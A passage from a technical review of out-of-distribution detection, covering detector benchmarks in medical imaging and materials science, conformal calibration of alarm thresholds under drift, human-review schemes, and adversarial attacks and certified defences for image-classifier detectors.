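Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, found that the change can be severe. They used CLIP, a network that matches images to text, and kept it unchanged. For photographs, the ordinary data were 100 ImageNet classes and the unusual data came from iNaturalist. For images of the colon and rectum, five tissue types were ordinary and three others were unusual.

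| Detector | AUROC, photographs | AUROC, tissue |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Similarity to class names (MCM) | 0.977 | 0.312 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 |

The two best detectors on photographs did worse than guessing on tissue. Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to measure each detector on a small labelled sample from the place of use and give it the weight

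w = max(0, 2A − 1),

where A is its AUROC on that sample. A detector with A = 0.80 gets a weight of 0.60, and one with A = 0.31 gets none. Language-model agents then choose which detectors to run on each image, with a budget of three, and the system averages their scores by weight.

The improvement came from weighting the detectors. Averaging all nine equally gave an AUROC of 0.686 on tissue, and weighting them raised it to 0.787. The full system reached 0.763 with 2.6 detectors per image, but choosing detectors at random under the same weights did just as well (0.766 with 2.3). The best single detector had 0.799. Wisell and Sekeh note that an operator can't know in advance which detector that is, but the labelled sample could reveal it. They don't report how well picking the detector with the highest A would work.

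The sample also contained the same three unusual tissue types as the test. The experiment therefore shows that local examples can identify a good detector for known kinds of unusual input, but not how well that detector would do on a fourth type. Better features helped more than the choice of detector. With a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, the best single detector reached 0.936.

Detection worked well in a 2026 study of lung cancer, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*. Its classifier divides each microscope slide into many tiles, and the score for a slide with N tiles is

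S = 1 − (1/N) Σ max p_k,

which is one minus the average top probability. The best version of the classifier separated ordinary slides from a constructed set of unusual ones with an AUROC of 0.960. At a threshold where 90% of its alarms were correct, it caught 91.9% of the unusual slides. The standard version of the network never reached 90% correct alarms. That share depends on how common unusual slides are in the test, so a clinic that rarely sees them should expect a lower one.

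Averaging over tiles may partly explain this success. Suppose the average scores of ordinary and unusual tiles differ by half a standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of only 0.64 for a single tile. Averaging 25 independent tiles would increase the separation fivefold and raise the AUROC to 0.96. The real gain is smaller because tiles from one slide resemble each other. A detector that scores single images doesn't get this gain at all.

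A detector that works well on one type of unfamiliar medical image may do worse on another. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (2026) describes a classifier of organs in CT scans. Its uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.978 for detecting photographs of skin but 0.733 for detecting microscope images of tissue, although neither looks like a CT scan to a person.

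A change as small as the colour of ink can also matter. In tests on skin photographs marked with coloured ink, Anthony and colleagues found that the performance of feature-based scores fell more than that of confidence-based scores when the ink's colour differed from that of the lesions. They traced this to directions in which the features of ordinary images already vary widely, which the Mahalanobis score therefore gives little weight to. Removing those directions from the features reduced the problem for several detectors. Large colour charts in the photographs were easy to detect whatever their colour, so a good result on large foreign objects is weak evidence of a good result on small ones.

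### Materials science: a missing signal or a missed one

Post-hoc detectors did worst in a materials science benchmark. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 of them in *MOOD* (not the language-model benchmark of the same name) on graph neural networks, which represent a material as a network of linked atoms. These networks predict a number, such as stiffness, instead of a class. The tests covered five properties, four architectures and 15 ways of splitting materials into two groups, for example by whether they are oxides or have cubic crystals. Each network trained on the larger group, and the smaller one served as the unusual data. The team dropped splits with too few materials, which left 264 settings.

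Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The best one, which compares a material's features with those of the most similar training example, averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both groups, much as Li and colleagues did with their oracle. If this classifier also fails, the features probably lack the signal. If it succeeds where the detectors fail, the features contain a signal that the detectors miss.

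| Predicted property | Classifier with labels | Average of 15 detectors | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy (perovskites) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a signal exists for the first two properties but detectors fail to pick it up, and that there is no signal for the other three. The second conclusion is well supported. A small neural network given the same labels did no better than the linear classifier, and the groups could differ substantially in chemical composition without that difference appearing in the features. A network can predict bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, from rough quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, so training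 does little to make it preserve the details of composition.

The first conclusion needs qualifying because the labelled classifier beat the best detector by only 0.03 to 0.04, less than the 0.05 that Yu's group requires for calling a signal missed. The averages also mix a few settings where the classifier was nearly perfect with many where it found nothing. It did significantly better than chance in 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus, so even for these two properties, most settings showed no clear signal that a better detector could use.

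Some of these failures may be harmless, because the networks' predictions were worse on the unusual materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. Within those 153, the best detector's AUROC was about 0.18 higher when the ratio of the error on unusual materials to the error on ordinary ones was twice as large. But holding back the predictions that a detector flagged most strongly closed at most 37% of the gap between holding back predictions at random and always holding back the worst ones.

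The benchmark doesn't include ensembles, training on outliers, or scores that use earlier layers, such as GRAM. Its result covers detectors that use only the final features of networks that predict numbers, and one of the omitted approaches might do better.

### Re-testing a detector on one's own model

An operator can check a published detector with a fairly small experiment:

1. **Use the exact network that will run in practice**, with the same image processing. Compare at least one logit score, one distance score and one that uses earlier layers, and include MSP as a baseline.
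2. **Collect local examples.** Take ordinary inputs from the place of use that played no part in training, and several kinds of unusual input that matter there. Keep at least one kind out of every choice until the final test.
3. **Report each kind separately, with its margin of error.** For a true AUROC of 0.80, the margin is about ±0.12 with 25 ordinary and 25 unusual inputs, and ±0.04 with 250 of each. The smaller sample is enough to reject a detector that scores 0.30, but can't show whether 0.80 is better than 0.75.
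4. **If every detector is close to 0.5, train a linear classifier on labelled features** and test it on examples it hasn't seen. If it succeeds, try other detectors. If it fails, change the features, for instance by using a network pretrained on similar data.
5. **If the network will be retrained regularly, repeat the test with several seeds** and report the range. For a network that will stay fixed, one careful test of that network is enough.
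6. **Test again after every update.** *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (2026), which used scans from 73 sites in eight countries, warns that an update can make an old threshold unreliable. Setting a new one takes fresh examples of the model's successes and failures, and failures are slow to find when the model is good.

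## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid

A detector that ranks inputs well still needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Calibrating the detector means choosing this threshold so that a known share of ordinary inputs exceeds it. The operator scores ordinary inputs not used in training and sets the threshold so that, say, 5% of them score higher.

Setting the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but it doesn't measure the miss rate, because no unusual inputs are used to set it. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) note in *ASAT* that when a threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, miss rates on the OpenOOD benchmark range from 32% to 91%.

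### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn this rough procedure into an exact guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard formula. With n calibration scores, a new input x gets

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above S(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the target false-alarm rate.

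Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and α is 0.05. If seven of them are at or above the new score, p = 8/100 = 0.08 and the input passes. If only two are, p = 0.03 and the detector flags it. The detector flags an input when at most four calibration scores are at or above the input's score, so the threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score.

If the new input is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The detector raises an alarm for five of those places, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any score, even random numbers, so it doesn't limit how many out-of-distribution inputs the detector misses.

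With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 scores can't support a false-alarm target below 1%. Systems that take frequent readings often need a much lower target. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses α = 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration scores. Because its data is sampled every ten seconds, that rate still means a false alarm about every three hours.

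The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new ordinary input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but video frames don't because each resembles the one before. A few unusual seconds of video could therefore take all the top ranks. One solution is to treat a whole recording as a single input, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) does.

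In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) also scored whole videos, for a robot that reads gauges, but they don't claim the guarantee because lighting, operators and hardware change. Their detector counted a video as unusual only if its score exceeded two thresholds, one set from 45 videos of successful readings and the other from 37 videos of known failures. With the thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, a score based on next-frame prediction errors caught 48 of 53 unusual videos. It caught 41 at the 95th percentile and none at the maximum.

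### Whose false-alarm rate is 5%?

The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. Bates and colleagues explain that the actual false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is Beta(5, 95), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 1,999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

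A stricter cut-off makes it more likely that the false-alarm rate will be acceptable for the particular calibration set in use, but it also misses more out-of-distribution inputs. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 90% probability. With 99 calibration scores, the operator would have to flag only inputs with p ≤ 0.02. The false-alarm rate would then exceed 5% for about 4% of calibration sets, compared with 12% for a cut-off of 0.03.

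The 5% also averages over different kinds of ordinary input. Suppose a hospital takes 90% of its scans on a new machine, where the false-alarm rate is 3%, and 10% on an old one, where it is 23%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, but an ordinary scan from the old machine is almost eight times as likely to cause a false alarm. The false alarms on Swahili conversations, described in a later section, are a similar problem. Calibrating each machine separately would fix this if the hospital has enough scans from both. But this only works for groups that someone thought to separate, and guaranteeing the rate for every possible combination of input features is much harder.

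### How many alarms are correct

Even when the false-alarm rate is accurate, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs are unusual, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the miss rate is 64.4%. That miss rate is the best result for an ImageNet classifier on the lookalikes in Fi-ImageNet-1k. In the second column, the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and the miss rate rises to 80%, a figure assumed for illustration.

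| | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs caught | 356 | 200 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Time to check them, at one minute each | 838 hours | 170 hours |

A better score alone wouldn't solve this. Even if a detector caught all 1,000 unusual inputs, only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct at a 5% false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct while still catching 356 unusual inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.036%. Just defining a threshold for that rate would take at least 2,800 calibration scores. The proportion of correct alarms also depends on the share of inputs that are unusual, which, as Krumpl and colleagues note, nobody knows in advance.

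An operator who can wait for a batch of inputs can control the share of false alarms directly, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the batch's m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags those k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is at most α, if the ordinary inputs are independent. (A batch with no alarms counts as zero.)

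This guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any outliers. Bates's group tested a refined version on seven datasets, with 10% outliers in each test set and a target of 20% of alarms being false. It caught 98% of the outliers in one dataset and none in another. A stricter version, meant to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets, lowered the share caught in a dataset of digits from 42% to 10%.

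To flag 1,000 of the million inputs above at the same 20% target, the operator needs their p-values to be at most 0.2 × 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.0002. That would require at least 4,999 calibration scores and a detector that ranks many unusual inputs above almost every ordinary one.

### When ordinary inputs drift

A threshold stops giving the intended false-alarm rate when the scores of ordinary inputs change. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1.645, which gives 5% false alarms. If a new camera raises every score by 0.5, the false-alarm rate becomes 12.6%. If it lowers them by 0.5, the rate drops to 1.6%. The detector may then miss more unusual inputs, because the new camera probably lowers their scores too, so the drop in false alarms does not show that the detector has improved.

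The alarm rate is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause. With a share π of unusual inputs, a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, it equals

(1 − π)f + π(1 − m).

With the original threshold and a miss rate of 64.4%, an alarm rate of 12.6% could come from the new camera or from a quarter of inputs becoming unusual. Someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which. The alarm rate is also too coarse to reveal rare unusual inputs. In the base-rate example, replacing 1,000 ordinary inputs with unusual ones adds about 306 alarms to an expected 50,000, and chance alone makes that total vary by about 218.

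A sequence of p-values contains more information than a count of alarms. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on conformal test martingales, which work like repeated bets that the data have changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones, or 0 to sit out. It must choose ε before seeing p. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no strategy can expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitor runs. Betting on small p-values, fourteen consecutive values of 0.1 would be enough, since 1.4¹⁴ is about 111.

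This can be too sensitive, because not every change does harm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, and the calibration data already include many of them, the operator would rather adjust for the change than retrain the model. Their method adjusts by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current patients. It raises an alarm if the patients become much older than those in the data, or if a new microbe changes how risk depends on age. Detecting the microbe's effect requires the patients' outcomes, which in many systems arrive late or never.

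Reweighting works only if every kind of ordinary input that occurs in use has some chance of appearing in the calibration data, a condition that *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states formally. If the calibration data includes no patients over 90, reweighting it cannot provide an estimate of their normal scores.

Some drift barely affects a threshold. *VX-One* (2026) tested conformal calibration on software that a classifier labels as harmless or malicious. A second classifier could tell later weeks' files from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64, so the features had drifted. Yet reweighting changed the share of correct labels covered by at most 2.2 points, in no consistent direction. *VX-One* also warns that old and new inputs may still differ in ways a classifier couldn't learn, even if it can't separate them.

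### What recalibration can hide

When ordinary inputs have drifted, a detector can be recalibrated on recent ones, but these may include unusual inputs that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that such inputs usually make a detector raise too few alarms. Suppose a detector has 99 calibration inputs and flags a new input only if at most four of them score higher, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If three of the 99 are unusual and have the three highest scores, an ordinary input raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top two among itself and the 96 ordinary calibration inputs. The false-alarm rate falls to 2.1%, and the detector misses more unusual inputs.

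Deleting the highest scores without checking them causes the opposite error. If all 99 inputs are ordinary and the operator removes the top three, the threshold drops to the original seventh-highest score and the false-alarm rate rises to 7%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only the confirmed outliers.

A recalibration that changes the score itself can still work with slightly contaminated data. *SPARC* (2026) adjusts industrial inspection detectors to new conditions using only two to eight images that someone has verified as normal. When three of eight images were defective, the adjustment still raised AUROC by 4.4 points on average, and when four were defective, it raised it by 1.3. Its ability to locate the defect within the image got worse at lower levels of contamination. The experiment didn't test calibration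 on an unfiltered stream.

Some systems recalibrate continuously. In simulations with gradual drift and sudden jumps, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) found that adaptive p-values stayed close to the correct values and did better than p-values based only on the first 100 readings. But a detector that adapts to harmless drift can also adapt to a fault.

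Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works this out exactly for a common rule. After each input the threshold changes by

η(e − α),

where e is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not, and η sets the speed of adaptation. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet input lowers it by 0.005. Adding up these steps shows that the number of alarms beyond the expected 10% always equals the total change in the threshold divided by η. So as long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate must be 10%, whatever arrives.

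A fault that suddenly raises all scores by 4 standard deviations therefore produces about 4/0.05 = 80 extra alarms, and then the alarm rate returns to normal although the fault is still there. In Atarmla's simulation, the rate peaked at 26% after this sudden fault, but never exceeded 14% during a fault that grew slowly to 8 standard deviations. An operator watching only the alarm rate could easily overlook the slower fault, even though the threshold had moved a long way, so it is worth recording the threshold too and keeping the original for comparison.

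The alarm rate can also reveal smaller lasting increases than the usual statistics suggest. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so over 800 inputs the rate varies by only 0.40 points, rather than the 1.06 expected if alarms were independent. In 40 simulated runs, a check based on the smaller figure detected a lasting excess of 1.2 points every time, while a check based on the larger figure never detected it.

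No better check can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a monitor must tolerate any drift of up to v per input without exceeding its false-alarm rate. If a fault grows at 2v while harmless drift runs at −v, the net change is v, which the monitor cannot distinguish from permitted drift. Atarmla proves that any fault growing at up to 2v can go undetected in this way, however large it eventually becomes. This is a worst case, and a monitor may still detect the fault on average if harmless drift rarely offsets it.

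### Using human review to control misses

To control the miss rate, the operator needs labels for some of the inputs the detector accepted. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) proposed using experts' labels to adjust the threshold during deployment, and Yamada and colleagues extended this to adjusting the score too. In their system, a person labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each unusual input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because only about one in five is checked. The system then picks the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the estimated miss rate, plus a margin for error, below 5%.

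The miss rate stayed below 5% when CIFAR-10 was the ordinary data and the unusual data didn't change. It temporarily rose above 5% when the unusual images switched halfway through from ones far from the ordinary data to ones near it. Learning a new score from the labels let the system accept far more ordinary images than adjusting the threshold alone. The gain was over 40% when both methods started from the energy score. The formal guarantee assumes that the unusual data don't change, and it covers a more cautious version of the algorithm than the one tested.

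The number of labels needed depends heavily on the base rate. The system flags every input until it has collected enough unusual ones to estimate the miss rate. In the experiments one input in five was unusual, so collecting 100 unusual inputs took about 500 labels. At one in 1,000 it would take about 100,000. Later checks also require many labels. In the base-rate example with 5% false alarms, the detector accepts about 950,000 inputs, of which 644 are unusual. Labelling a random 20% of the accepted inputs means checking 190,000 to find about 129 misses.

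In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) limit physician review to 5% of a stream of medical images. Their system selects images whose scores lie near an estimated boundary, on the side that looks ordinary, and adjusts the scores of later images according to their similarity to the reviewed ones. Across four benchmarks, the average FPR@95 fell from 72.6% to 60.3% and the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.819. The experiment used existing labels in place of physicians' answers, so it didn't include human error.

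Most of the improvement came from two benchmarks. The miss rate fell from 51% to 22% on images of colon tissue and from 85% to 68% on one set of skin images, but it fell by 2 points or less on the other two benchmarks. Choosing the images for review at random worked almost as well, with an average miss rate of 62.5%. An operator might prefer random review because it can also uncover unusual inputs that the detector confidently accepted, which a search near the boundary would skip.

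## Testing with corrupted and deliberately misleading inputs

A detector in use will receive images degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, and may also receive images that someone has altered to get past it. The two kinds need separate tests. Accidental corruption does not depend on the detector, so a fixed list of corruptions gives a reasonable sample of it. But an attacker looks for the change that the detector handles worst, which may be too small for a person to see.

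### Accidental corruption

Researchers usually apply 15 to 22 kinds of corruption, often at five levels of severity. How to interpret the results depends on which images they corrupt and whether they count it as an error when a detector flags a corrupted image.

*DisCoPatch* (2025) treats corrupted images as unusual. For fDBD, the detector based on distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, it reports these AUROCs with a ResNet-50 classifier:

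| Corruption | Mildest level | Middle level | Severest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.727 |
| Fog | 0.718 | 0.797 | 0.910 |
| Motion blur | 0.712 | 0.877 | 0.970 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.714 | 0.885 | 0.990 |
| Contrast | 0.761 | 0.896 | 0.999 |

An AUROC of 0.990 means that a threshold accepting 95% of clean images flags at least 80% of the noisy ones. Every noisy image that passes scores lower than the 5% of clean images that the detector flags. If more than 20% of noisy images passed, these misranked pairs alone would lower the AUROC by more than 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the "full-spectrum" test, which counts corrupted ordinary images as ordinary. An operator who counts alarms on corrupted images as errors needs this test.

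Another test corrupts the unusual images to see whether damage can hide them from the detector. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, applied 22 corruptions to unusual images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They had expected any corruption to make such images easier to detect. But geometric changes and blurring raised the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate about fivefold on two sets of everyday photographs, from 7% and 11%. On handwritten digits and a set of internet photographs, the same corruptions lowered the miss rate modestly.

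A dirty lens affects every picture, so the most realistic test for it corrupts both the in-distribution and the out-of-distribution images, as *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) does at the highest severity. *TASTE* (2026) tests 19 corruptions at five severities and reports that detection varies substantially with the type of corruption. An average over corruptions can therefore mislead, and an operator should look at the results for the types that the system is likely to encounter.

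### Why a small chosen change can move a score so far

Most detection scores for image classifiers are differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in a pixel value changes the score at a definite rate. The gradient g lists these rates, one for each pixel value. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is approximately

ε Σ |gᵢ|.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that the score changes with each pixel value at a rate of 0.1 in size (an invented figure), and that ε is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or 8/255. If every pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.1 ≈ 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.17. For comparison, the energy scores of the ordinary photograph and the house number in Liu and colleagues' example differed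 by 4.1.

The formula treats the score as a linear function, so reversing every change moves the score equally far the other way. An attacker can therefore lower the score of an unusual image until the detector accepts it, or raise the score of an ordinary one until the detector flags it. The second kind of attack could overwhelm the people who check alarms with false alarms. The linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, so research attacks take many small steps.

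### Detectors under attack

Song and colleagues attacked six detectors, assuming an attacker who knows the whole system and can change an image by up to 8 brightness steps. The attacker had to get an unusual image past the detector and make the classifier give it a chosen label. The table shows miss rates on ImageNet pictures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The last two columns are for classifiers trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training).

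| Detector | Standard, no attack | Standard, attacked | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100.0% | 72.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 88.7% | 46.0% | 47.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1% | 100.0% | 68.6% | 65.6% |
| Autoencoder | 53.5% | 82.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

ODIN missed every attacked image in all four sets of real pictures, but the Mahalanobis detector still caught every attacked image of pure noise.

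Adversarial training appears to help, but it made detection much worse when nobody was attacking. Song and colleagues found that the features of ordinary and unusual images overlapped considerably after such training. The last column also understates the miss rate under attack. ODIN's true miss rate can't be lower under attack than without one, because an attacker who only wants to pass the detector could submit the image unaltered and succeed 72.8% of the time. The measured attack succeeded less often because it also had to produce the chosen label.

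Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, tested whether detectors notice when someone has altered an ordinary image to fool the classifier. They ran four attacks on classifiers of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, and applied 16 post-hoc detectors. The strongest attacks changed the classifier's label for nearly every image. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard research attack, succeeded on 99.97% of images. None of the 16 detectors gave satisfactory results. Only two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, caught some of the altered images, and they did so for only three of the four attacks on ResNet-50.

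Whether the detector should flag such images is debatable. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that treating altered ordinary images as out-of-distribution causes unnecessary alarms. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but if the classifier now labels it a truck, most operators would want the alarm.

### Aiming the attack at the detector

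Lorenz and colleagues used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Failing such a test counts against a detector, but passing it would prove little, since a real attacker who knew about the detector would also try to evade it.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score based on whether a classifier's decision stays the same when the image changes slightly. Against an attack not designed to evade the score, it separated clean from altered images with an AUROC of 0.83 for changes of up to 2 brightness steps and 0.73 for up to 8. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell to 0.370 and 0.023, because the attack made the classifier very confident in the wrong class. When the attack was also designed to evade the new score, detection collapsed, though the attack then changed the classifier's decision less often. The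 paper does not claim that the score is robust, because it did not test stronger attacks of this kind.

A thorough test gives the attacker full access to the detector. For *TriScore* (2026), a detector that combines three scores, the simulated attacker knows the calibration settings and tries to change the classifier's label while keeping the combined score in the accepted range. One component is hard to differentiate, so the test approximates its gradient. The testers first checked that their differentiable version gave the same scores as the real detector on clean images, because otherwise an attack might fail only because the two didn't match.

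In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested attacks in both directions. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median score, with a bonus for images that look ordinary and whose scores vary little between copies. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker altered unusual images by up to 8 brightness steps so that they would pass, MSP had an AUROC of 0.038. ROSS raised this to 0.527, a large improvement but still barely better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, ROSS raised the AUROC from 0.057 to 0.375.

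The amount of added noise sets a trade-off between clean and attacked images. These AUROCs are for ROSS with GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities:

| Noise level | No attack | Unusual images altered to pass | Ordinary images altered to be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 | 0.448 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 | 0.569 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 | 0.558 |

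Testing attacks only on ordinary images, or only on unusual ones, would have made some rival detectors look better than they are. PRO changes an image to lower the classifier's confidence before scoring it. With GEN, it had an AUROC of 0.719 when the attacker altered ordinary images by up to 4 steps, but 0.413 when the attacker altered unusual ones.

The attacks in the table target the underlying GEN score, not ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also attacked the complete detector, but this attack was slightly weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They attribute this to the random noise, which makes the gradients unreliable. But the best attack on the complete detector can't be weaker than an attack on one of its parts, so their attack must have missed more damaging changes. The AUROCs under attack are therefore upper limits on how well ROSS would do against the best attacker.

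### Training on altered outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about example outliers, but not about slightly altered versions of them. A method called ACET searches a small region around each outlier for the image the classifier is most confident about, then trains the classifier to be less confident about that image.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing pixel values by up to 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps. With house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, the AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.037 for the classifier trained with outlier exposure, but only from 0.966 to 0.880 for the one trained with ACET.

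Later tests were less favourable. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested published models trained with ACET and a related method, ATOM. The models' developers had reported near-perfect detection under changes of up to 8 steps. Meinke and colleagues used stronger attacks limited to about 2.5 steps, which reduced the AUROC of the ATOM model for CIFAR-10 from 0.996 to 0.086 on house numbers. The ACET model for CIFAR-10 still scored 0.876, but the one for CIFAR-100 fell to zero. Such models are hard to test partly because this training can make their confidence completely flat around an outlier. The gradient is then zero, so a simple attack has no direction to follow and the detector looks safer than it is.

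The choice of training outliers also matters here. *RODEO* (2025) reports better detection under attack after training on generated outliers that are varied and close to the ordinary data, though it notes that detection is generally still much worse under attack than without an attack.

### How interval bounds give a certificate

A failed attack doesn't show that no successful one exists. A certificate does, for a stated region around a stated image. Interval bound propagation obtains one by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. For a ReLU layer with weights W and constants b, the upper limit is

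ū′ = ReLU(W₊ū + W₋u̲ + b),

where ū and u̲ are the upper and lower limits from the previous layer, W₊ contains the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones. Swapping ū and u̲ gives the new lower limit.

Take a toy network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, which may each change by 0.1:

1. The pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The first hidden value is h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). Its lower limit is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, and its upper limit is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9.
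3. The second is h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0.7 and 1.1.
4. The output is g = 1 − h₁ − 2h₂, so it is at most 1 − 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.7.
5. If the network's probability that the image is ordinary is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), no permitted change can raise it above 0.332.

The probability is 0.198 for the unaltered image, and its true maximum in the region is 0.289. The bound is higher because step 4 combines the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, which no single image produces together. This gap can grow from layer to layer, so the method suits small networks trained to keep the bounds tight.

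Bitterwolf and colleagues trained whole classifiers in this way and called the method GOOD. For one picture of a chimpanzee, they certified that no change of up to 0.01 could give any CIFAR-10 class a confidence of 22.7% or more. (With ten classes, 10% is complete uncertainty.)

Meinke and colleagues' later method, ProoD, certifies only a small network that estimates the probability q that an image is ordinary. An unrestricted classifier supplies the class probabilities, and the final probability of each class is

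q × (classifier's probability) + (1 − q)/K.

Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With q at most 0.332 and ten classes, the limit is 0.40.

ProoD also addresses the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs extremely far from the training data. The last layer of its small network has only negative weights, as in the toy example. In that example, multiplying both pixels by 10 changes g from −1.4 to −23, so q falls almost to zero. Meinke and colleagues prove that the confidence of every class approaches 1/K as an input is scaled up like this, under a condition that held in all their checks.

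### What a certificate costs

The guaranteed AUROC compares a classifier's confidence on unaltered ordinary images with the highest confidence the certificate allows for each unusual one. Meinke and colleagues report it for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100 images, with changes of up to 0.01. GOOD-100 enforces the confidence bound on all training outliers, and GOOD-80 only on the easiest 80%.

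| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0 |
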